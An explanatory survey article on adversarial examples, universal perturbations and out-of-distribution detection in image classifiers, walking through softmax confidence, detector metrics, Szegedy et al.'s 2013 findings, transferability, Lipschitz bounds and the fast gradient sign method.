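# Adversarial examples, universal perturbations and how deep classifiers respond to unfamiliar inputs

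## Confidence, perturbations and inputs from outside the training data

An image classifier is a trained neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". These networks can come close to human accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they also fail in ways that people do not. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small to see can switch the label a classifier gives a photograph. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture an adversarial example. In 2016 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations, each of which is a single fixed pattern that changes the label of most photographs when added to them.

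Classifiers can also fail on inputs that no one has tampered with. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, possibly with near certainty. This matters wherever a machine acts on the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for the European market that meets a Chinese traffic sign. Its sign detector has no correct label for the sign, so the safe course is to detect the problem and use a fallback, such as a human driver.

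### From pixels to confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of scaling each number to between 0 and 1. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative.

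A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a picture produces the logits 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 152.1, gives 97.6% for cat, 1.8% for dog and 0.7% for truck. The classifier's label is "cat", and its confidence, the largest probability, is 97.6%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the exponential grows so fast that small additions to a logit can change the probabilities a great deal. If the logit for cat rises from 5 to 7, the combined probability of the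 other two classes falls from 2.4% to 0.3%.

Adding 100 to all three logits, or subtracting 100 from them, leaves the confidence at 97.6%, because every exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level. If a low logit meant weak evidence for a class, a picture with hardly any evidence for any class could still be classified as a cat with 97.6% confidence, as long as the cat logit was four above the dog logit and five above the truck logit.

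The probabilities must also add up to one across the listed classes, so there is no output for "none of these". *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this a closed-world assumption: every input is supposed to belong to one of the predefined classes. The closest output to "none of these" is an even split, which with three classes means a confidence of 33.3%. But an even split is also the sensible output for a blurred photograph that might show any of the three, so softmax does not separate an ambiguous picture from one that belongs to none of the classes. Even splits are also uncommon in practice. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

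Adding a class for "anything else" helps a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs that resemble the examples in that class, but nobody can collect examples of everything. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

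### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution is the source of the training images, treated as a probability distribution over possible images. An input from the same source is in-distribution, or familiar, and one from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar. This definition is loose because almost any new camera or city is in some sense a different source, so researchers have had to say which differences they care about.

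Researchers usually distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the picture shows an object from none of the known classes, like the airplane given to the cat-and-dog classifier. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, the distribution of images, but not $p(y|x)$, the correct labelling of a given image.

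Changed appearance and new classes call for different behaviour. A classifier that sorts cats from dogs should still label a cat correctly at night, but it should decline to answer when shown an airplane, which has no correct label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), therefore treats new classes as the main target of OOD detection, while allowing that a cautious application such as medical imaging may also reject inputs whose appearance has changed. It also classes adversarial examples as covariate shift, which is correct by the definitions because a slightly altered cat is still a cat. This puts the best-known failure of image classifiers in a different category from the main concern of OOD detection.

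In practice, both shifts can happen at once, as when fog covers both known and unknown objects. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors under these conditions, and the accuracy of those that rely on information about the training distribution fell to roughly chance.

### Measuring a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input, with higher scores for inputs that seem familiar. It accepts inputs that score above a threshold and flags the rest. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which researchers began to test for this purpose in 2016.

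Researchers test a detector on two sets of images, one familiar and one unfamiliar. The familiar set might be test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the unfamiliar set might be images from a collection that shares no classes with it. The table below lists invented scores for 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images, from highest to lowest.

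| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8 | – |
| 0.97 | – | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9 | – |
| 0.90 | – | 1 |
| 0.85 | 2 | – |
| 0.70 | – | 1 |
| 0.60 | – | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1 | – |
| 0.40 | – | 1 |

One common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The 20 familiar and 5 unfamiliar images here form 100 pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.97 has 8 familiar images above it, the one at 0.90 has 17, those at 0.70 and 0.60 have 19 each, and the one at 0.40 has all 20. That makes 83 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. A perfect detector would reach 100%, and one that scored at random would get about 50%.

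AUROC covers all thresholds together, but a working detector has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A lower FPR95 is better. In the table, a threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images. It also accepts two of the five unfamiliar images, those at 0.97 and 0.90, so the FPR95 is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still accept a large share of unfamiliar images.

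Some papers swap the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of the shifted inputs and counts false alarms among the familiar ones. With only five unfamiliar images, the threshold would have to catch all five, which would also flag 12 of the 20 familiar images, or 60%. Without the swap, the same scores give 40%, though both measures have the same name.

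Both measures also depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the tester picks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) ran an established detector called ViM on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Against iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, ViM had an AUROC of 97.2% and an FPR95 of 11.6%. Against SSB-Hard, whose classes lie close to ImageNet's own, the figures were 70.7% and 89.6%.

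### The size of a perturbation

A perturbation is also a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the image, which an attacker adds to the original. To call it small, one needs a way of measuring it. Most work uses one of two norms. For a perturbation δ with entries $\delta_i$, they are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

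The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to thousands of dimensions. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 under both norms.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why papers write perturbation limits as fractions such as 8/255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most eight steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may alter every pixel at once. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to perturbations, uses this limit for CIFAR images and a stricter 4/255 for ImageNet. Its ℓ2 limit for CIFAR is 0.5.

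The two CIFAR limits, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, permit different perturbations. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A claim that a classifier resists "small" perturbations is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the norm and the size of the limit.

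Neither norm measures what people see. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and use norms as a workable approximation. They could make one ImageNet classifier err with a change nobody can see, altering only the lowest-order bit of each value, a single step out of 255. It is less clear whether people can see perturbations of 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared perturbations of that size with harmless edits using LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference on which identical images score zero. The perturbations averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing. On a minority of images, the perturbation was visible on close inspection. The limits in *RobustBench* are meant to guarantee that the true label of a familiar image stays the same, which is a weaker condition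 than invisibility.

### Four kinds of input

Experiments on false confidence have used four different kinds of picture, and writers often cite results for one as evidence about another. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) compared three of them on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, whose mean confidence on unaltered familiar images was 99%. The fourth kind is synthetic images that show nothing, such as random noise and the fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). That paper used a search procedure to produce patterns that people cannot recognise but a classifier labels with high confidence.

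| Input | Example | Right response | Confidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed familiar image | A ship, altered so that the label becomes "cat" | "Ship" | Sehwag and colleagues: 100% |
| Natural unfamiliar image | A mushroom, shown to a classifier with no such class | Flag it | Sehwag and colleagues: 53% |
| Synthetic image of nothing | Random noise, or a fooling image | Flag it | Hendrycks and Gimpel: 91% for noise; Nguyen and colleagues: 99.99% for fooling images |
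| Perturbed unfamiliar image | A mushroom, altered so that the label becomes "cat" | Flag it | Sehwag and colleagues: 100% |

The figures for synthetic images come from classifiers of handwritten digits, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest. A difference in classifiers is unlikely to explain the gap between 53% and 100%, because Sehwag and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 networks. The gap has more to do with how the images were obtained. Someone searched for the perturbed and fooling images because they produce a confident wrong answer, whereas nobody selected the mushroom for its effect on the classifier. Finding such images proves that they exist, but is little evidence of how often a camera would produce one.

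Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has not always distinguished instability near the training data from false confidence away from it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) begin *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* by observing that networks "tend to make high confidence predictions" even for irrelevant inputs. For this they cite, among other work, the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples and the 2016 discovery of universal perturbations. Yet the central experiments in both cases altered photographs of things the classifiers had learned to recognise, which leaves open whether the instability explains the false confidence.

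Instability and false confidence are different properties. A classifier is unstable if most familiar images lie very close, in some direction, to its decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the predicted label changes. It is falsely confident if the gap between its logits is large in parts of that space where there were no training images. A cat-and-dog classifier could resist every small perturbation and still label every airplane a dog with 99% confidence. Any slight perturbation could fool another classifier whose confidence on airplanes stayed near 50%. If real networks tend to show both faults together, the reason must be in how they learn.

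## 2013: Szegedy et al. find that tiny changes alter a classifier's answer

Researchers had generally assumed that a network which labels new photographs well is also stable close to its training photographs. A change too small to see leaves a dog looking like a dog, so a network that recognises dogs should keep its answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) defines the assumption in terms of a small radius ε around a training image $x$. For some such ε, the classifier should give the correct class a high probability for every input $x+r$ with $\|r\| < ε$. Many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that compare an input with stored examples, rest on the same idea. Arguments for deep networks had concerned inputs much further away, such as a familiar object seen from a new angle, which can change nearly every pixel, and good behaviour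 close by seemed to follow.

Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings that contradicted these expectations. One was about the individual units inside a network, and the other was the existence of adversarial examples, a term the paper introduced.

Researchers were attacking classifiers well before Szegedy et al. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004, when researchers first fooled linear spam filters. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. Their paper came out some months before Szegedy et al.'s, but the two projects overlapped. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) mentions a 2012 e-mail that refers to Szegedy's work. Szegedy et al.'s result was surprising in late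 2013 because imperceptible changes were enough to fool the best image classifiers of the day. In 2024 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, made Szegedy et al.'s paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

### Single units and random directions

Each layer of a network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its activations, with one number per unit. Szegedy and colleagues write this list as $\phi(x)$. Earlier researchers had tried to work out what a unit responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. If they all showed white flowers, the unit looked like a detector of white flowers. Formally, the method searches a set of held-out images for those with the largest values of

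$$\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that the product picks out unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random list $v$. The score then became a random weighted mixture of all the units in the layer.

The random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits that most activated one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, while those that scored highest on one random mixture shared a loop at the lower left. The same happened with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that single units have no special status.

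The evidence for this was thin, consisting of rows of pictures judged by eye. In his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. Subjects in one psychology experiment found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. Shalizi wanted to know how much meaning people would read into an equally large random set of training images, a control that Szegedy et al.'s paper lacks.

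In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units detected instead of judging the units by eye. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, body parts and objects. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the areas where it responded most strongly overlapped enough with the areas people had marked. They tested the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and then 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, which contradicts the claim of Szegedy and colleagues that single units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures.

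The mixtures still contained all the information in the original units. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the mixtures and 51.9% without them. A classifier can therefore work about as well whether or not its units make sense to people. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) traces the special status of some directions to the activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer. With functions that favoured other directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that networks may also store more features than they have units, by letting the features overlap. Later researchers also used these overlapping features to explain adversarial examples.

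### Searching for the smallest change

To find an adversarial example, Szegedy and colleagues picked a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of colour values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image.

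This problem is hard to solve directly, because the condition $f(x+r)=l$ is all or nothing. An image either has the label or does not, which gives a search procedure no hint of whether it is getting warmer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the classifier's loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

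The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. If it gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.1%, the loss for that label is 6.9, and at 90% it is 0.1. The loss changes smoothly with the pixels, so its gradient shows how to change each pixel to make "ostrich" more likely. The attack uses this gradient to adjust the image and keeps fixed the weights that ordinary training would adjust.

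Szegedy and colleagues solved the new problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the loss curves. The constant $c$ sets the price of a large perturbation. If it is too high, the best choice is to leave the image almost unchanged and the label stays correct. If it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The right value is the highest at which the attack still succeeds. (Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the lowest $c$, which makes sense only if the constant multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation.)

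Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, describe the search for a version with the constant on the loss. They start from a tiny value and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly try the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked, starting each attempt from the best perturbation so far. On an ImageNet network, the optimiser adjusts 146,523 numbers, one per colour value. A large network has far more weights than that, so an attack takes much less computation than training.

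This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS may return a larger perturbation than necessary. The perturbation sizes in the paper are therefore upper limits on the distance to the nearest wrong label.

### How small the changes were

The attack succeeded on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per value,

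$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}}$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $n$ the number of values. This is the ℓ2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$. On 64 AlexNet images the average was 0.0065, or less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In the examples they published, which they say they picked at random, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". They also fooled a car detector built on a network that had learned from about ten million YouTube images without labels.

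Szegedy and colleagues compared several classifiers on MNIST. Adversarial changes with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced two small networks, each with two hidden layers and a test error of about 1.6%, to 0% accuracy on their own training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of the adversarial distortion, did much less damage. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but accuracy was still 51%.

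Geometry explains much of this difference. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a distortion of 0.063 is a step of length 0.063 × √784 = 0.063 × 28 ≈ 1.8 in a carefully chosen direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total length of about 28, but it is spread over 784 independent directions. It moves the image by only about 1 along any one of them, less than the 1.8 that the attack needed. Noise as small as the adversarial distortion would move the image by about 0.06 in the attack's direction. An image can therefore lie close to the decision boundary even if random noise never pushes it across.

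Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples for three classifiers with no hidden layers, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels. They trained these with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. With little weight decay, changing the classifier's answer took an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the deeper networks. With very strong weight decay it took 0.14, but that classifier also misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. The linear explanation of adversarial examples, proposed a year later, built on the vulnerability of such simple models.

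Szegedy and colleagues also added adversarial examples to training. A two-layer network trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on ordinary digits, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout. Accuracy improved only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images. They did not report whether the network was any harder to attack.

### The same examples on other networks

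Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were accidents of one training run, in which case a second network should classify them correctly. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained two networks on the first half, one with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and the other with 123 and 456. They trained a third network, with the same 100-100 design, on the second half. All three had test errors of about 2%.

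They then computed minimal perturbations of the test digits for each network and tested the other two networks on the perturbed digits. In a further test, they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. The table gives the share of digits that each network got wrong.

| Perturbations | Size | 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half |
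|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for 100-100, first half | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for 123-456, first half | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for 100-100, second half | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for 100-100, first half | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for 123-456, first half | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for 100-100, second half | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
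| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Minimal perturbations transferred poorly. Those made for the first network led to an error rate of 26.2% on the 123-456 network but only 5.9% on the network trained on the other half, which misread about 2% of unaltered digits. This is expected, because a minimal perturbation is only just large enough to cross the boundary of the network it was made for, and falls short if another network's boundary lies slightly further out.

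At 0.1 the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same size still caused error rates below 3%. The network trained on the other half had never seen the first network's training images, so its boundary must lie close to the digits in many of the same directions. The data mattered more than the design of the network. The two networks trained on the same half failed on 96% to 98% of each other's enlarged examples, compared with 22% to 50% when the halves differed. Both halves came from one collection, so the experiment does not show whether perturbations transfer between networks trained on data from different sources.

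In an earlier experiment, six classifiers shared all their training data. The one with the strongest weight decay already misclassified 21.2% of unaltered training digits, so its 21.1% error on examples made for the 100-100 network is weak evidence of transfer. Transfer between the two ordinary networks was clearer. The 100-100 network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a 200-200 network, but none of the images with larger random noise.

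Szegedy and colleagues described their adversarial examples as "somewhat universal", meaning that the same altered image could fool several networks. They made each perturbation for a single image, unlike the universal perturbations of 2016.

### A limit on instability

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the weights. They used the Lipschitz constant of a network, the smallest number $L$ for which

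$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+r)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

holds for every image and every perturbation, with $\phi$ now standing for the output of the last layer. If $L$ is 5, a perturbation can move the output by at most five times its own length.

A layer can stretch a perturbation by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. The layer's other steps don't raise this limit, because the constants it adds cancel when two inputs are compared, and its nonlinear step, which typically replaces negative values with zero, never moves two points further apart. The next layer can stretch the result again, so multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a limit for the whole network. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) believe that this was the first such bound for a neural network.

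For AlexNet, the five convolutional layers have limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers have 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is

$$2.75 \times 10 \times 7 \times 7.5 \times 11 \times 3.12 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 793{,}000$$

This leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, which have limits of their own.

A low limit would have ruled out small adversarial perturbations. The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|$, so if the top logit leads by a margin $m$, no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the label. With a margin of 10 and $L$ at 793,000, that length is about 0.000009. Changing one colour value by one step out of 255 is a perturbation of length 0.004. The guarantee is therefore useless for AlexNet, since it does not cover even the smallest change that an image file can record.

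A bound too large to guarantee stability does not prove that a network is fragile, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged. Multiplying the layers' limits together assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, throughout the network. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and leaves the second alone, while the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a limit of 10 and the product is 100, yet together they stretch every vector by exactly 10. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that, in an idealised network whose layers are unrelated to one another, each activation step lowers the true figure, relative to the product, by a factor of about π. Over eight layers, that is a factor of about 3,000.

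Measurements suggest that the overestimate is large. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the product of the layer limits was 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, but the greatest stretching they measured around 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44. The discrepancy grows with depth. For ResNet50, a much deeper network, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that the product exceeded the stretching measured on real images by about 40 orders of magnitude.

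Another problem is that the Lipschitz constant $L$ is informative about labels only in combination with the margin between the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes $L$ ten times larger and raises the classifier's confidence, but no label changes because the largest logit remains the largest. Shalizi also found the bound unpersuasive, because it covers the whole input space, while adversarial examples concern behavior close to particular images.

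Zou and colleagues provided better evidence of instability by comparing pairs of photographs. Across a million random pairs, the distance between the outputs was never more than 0.0073 times the distance between the images. The factor for a small change in the worst direction is 1.44, about 200 times as large. AlexNet's convolutional layers do not stretch perturbations enormously, but relative to their size, certain tiny changes affect the output much more than most of the large differences between real photographs.

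### Rare but dense

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a classifier could be highly accurate on test images and yet get them wrong after tiny changes. They conjectured that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)" and so lie close to virtually every test image.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete with an artificial classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It is right about every irrational number, such as π, and wrong about every rational one, such as 3.14. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability one, so the classifier would pass any random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so a tiny change can always produce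 a wrong answer. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training should produce such a strange rule.

The analogy cannot be literally true of neural networks. Their logits change continuously with the input, so if an image's correct logit is clearly the largest, every image within some small distance of it also gets the correct label. Adversarial examples can be near that image, but not arbitrarily near. For the same reason, if an adversarial example's wrong logit is clearly the largest, the images closest to it get the same wrong label, so it is not isolated the way a rational number is among the irrationals.

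Tabacof and Valle tested how stable these regions are by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. To remove the wrong label completely, they needed noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had created it. The unaltered images were more stable still. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that send more than 100 ImageNet photographs to freely chosen wrong labels. With 1,000 classes, 100 photographs can receive $1000^{100} = 10^{300}$ different combinations of labels. From such counts, the paper roughly estimates that $10^{O(100)}$ confidently labelled regions surround every image, a number with roughly hundreds of digits. The estimate depends on a toy model, but it fits the useful part of the conjecture, that wrong answers can be close to every image in some direction and still almost never turn up by chance.

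Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. They also did not test classifiers on unfamiliar inputs, such as a picture of a shoe given to a digit classifier.

Szegedy et al. reported labels and error rates but no confidence values. The definition of a minimal perturbation suggests that confidence should be low, because the smallest change that produces a new label ends at the decision boundary, where the two leading classes have equal probabilities and neither can exceed 50%. L-BFGS finds only an approximate solution, which may lie further inside the wrong class, but they did not measure how far.

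## 2014 to 2017: the linear explanation, fooling images and adversarial training

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had at first tended to blame the networks' extreme nonlinearity. The paper applied the same reasoning to inputs that don't depict anything, so linearity could explain both instability near the training data and false confidence far from it.

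### How small changes add up

Take a single unit that multiplies each of the $n$ values in an image $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the unit's activation becomes

$$w \cdot (x+\eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. The activation rises most if every value moves in the direction of its own weight's sign, so that $\eta_i = ε\,\text{sign}(w_i)$. Each value then adds $ε|w_i|$, which is never negative, so nothing cancels. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the total change is

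$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} ε\,|w_i| = ε m n$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528. With an average weight of 0.01 and ε at 0.007, the activation changes by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5. A gap of about four between logits is enough for 97% confidence, so a change of 10.5 could easily overturn a confident answer.

If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, and the weights are all the same size, each value adds or subtracts 0.00007 and most of these contributions cancel. The typical total is 0.00007 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03. The aligned perturbation is therefore 388 times as effective as random noise of the same ℓ∞ size. Doubling the width and height of the image would double that advantage, because the aligned total grows in proportion to $n$ and the random total in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

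Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear unit responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger. Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this design also makes the networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

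### The fast gradient sign method

If a deep network is close to linear around an image, the gradient of its loss can take the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = ε\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 had to compute the gradient many times for each image. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, that is about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

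For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also attacked a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM takes a step of fixed length, so it can move an input far beyond the decision boundary, whereas a minimal perturbation stops near it.

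These MNIST perturbations are visible, but people can still read the digits. A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white.

When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε along the attack direction for one digit, the logits changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions, rather than being scattered finely among other inputs like the rational numbers in Szegedy et al.'s analogy. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer, since a perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction to fool another network. If networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, they should also make the same mistakes. When a classifier with no hidden layers and a maxout network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label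 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares an image with stored points, matched the maxout network's wrong label 54.3% of the time. Chance would be about 11%, so the agreement is not confined to linear classifiers.

### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin objected that the original activation, $w \cdot x$, can also grow with $n$. If it grows as fast as $w \cdot \eta$, the perturbation is no more effective relative to the activation in a large image than in a small one. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with ℓ2 norms of 4.6 and 31, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier trained on the larger images was therefore no more vulnerable,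 although its inputs had about fifty times as many pixels. However, most of the new pixels were blends of their neighbours, so they added little information.

They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker must shift the right half past mid-grey, which a person would notice. Linearity and many dimensions are therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

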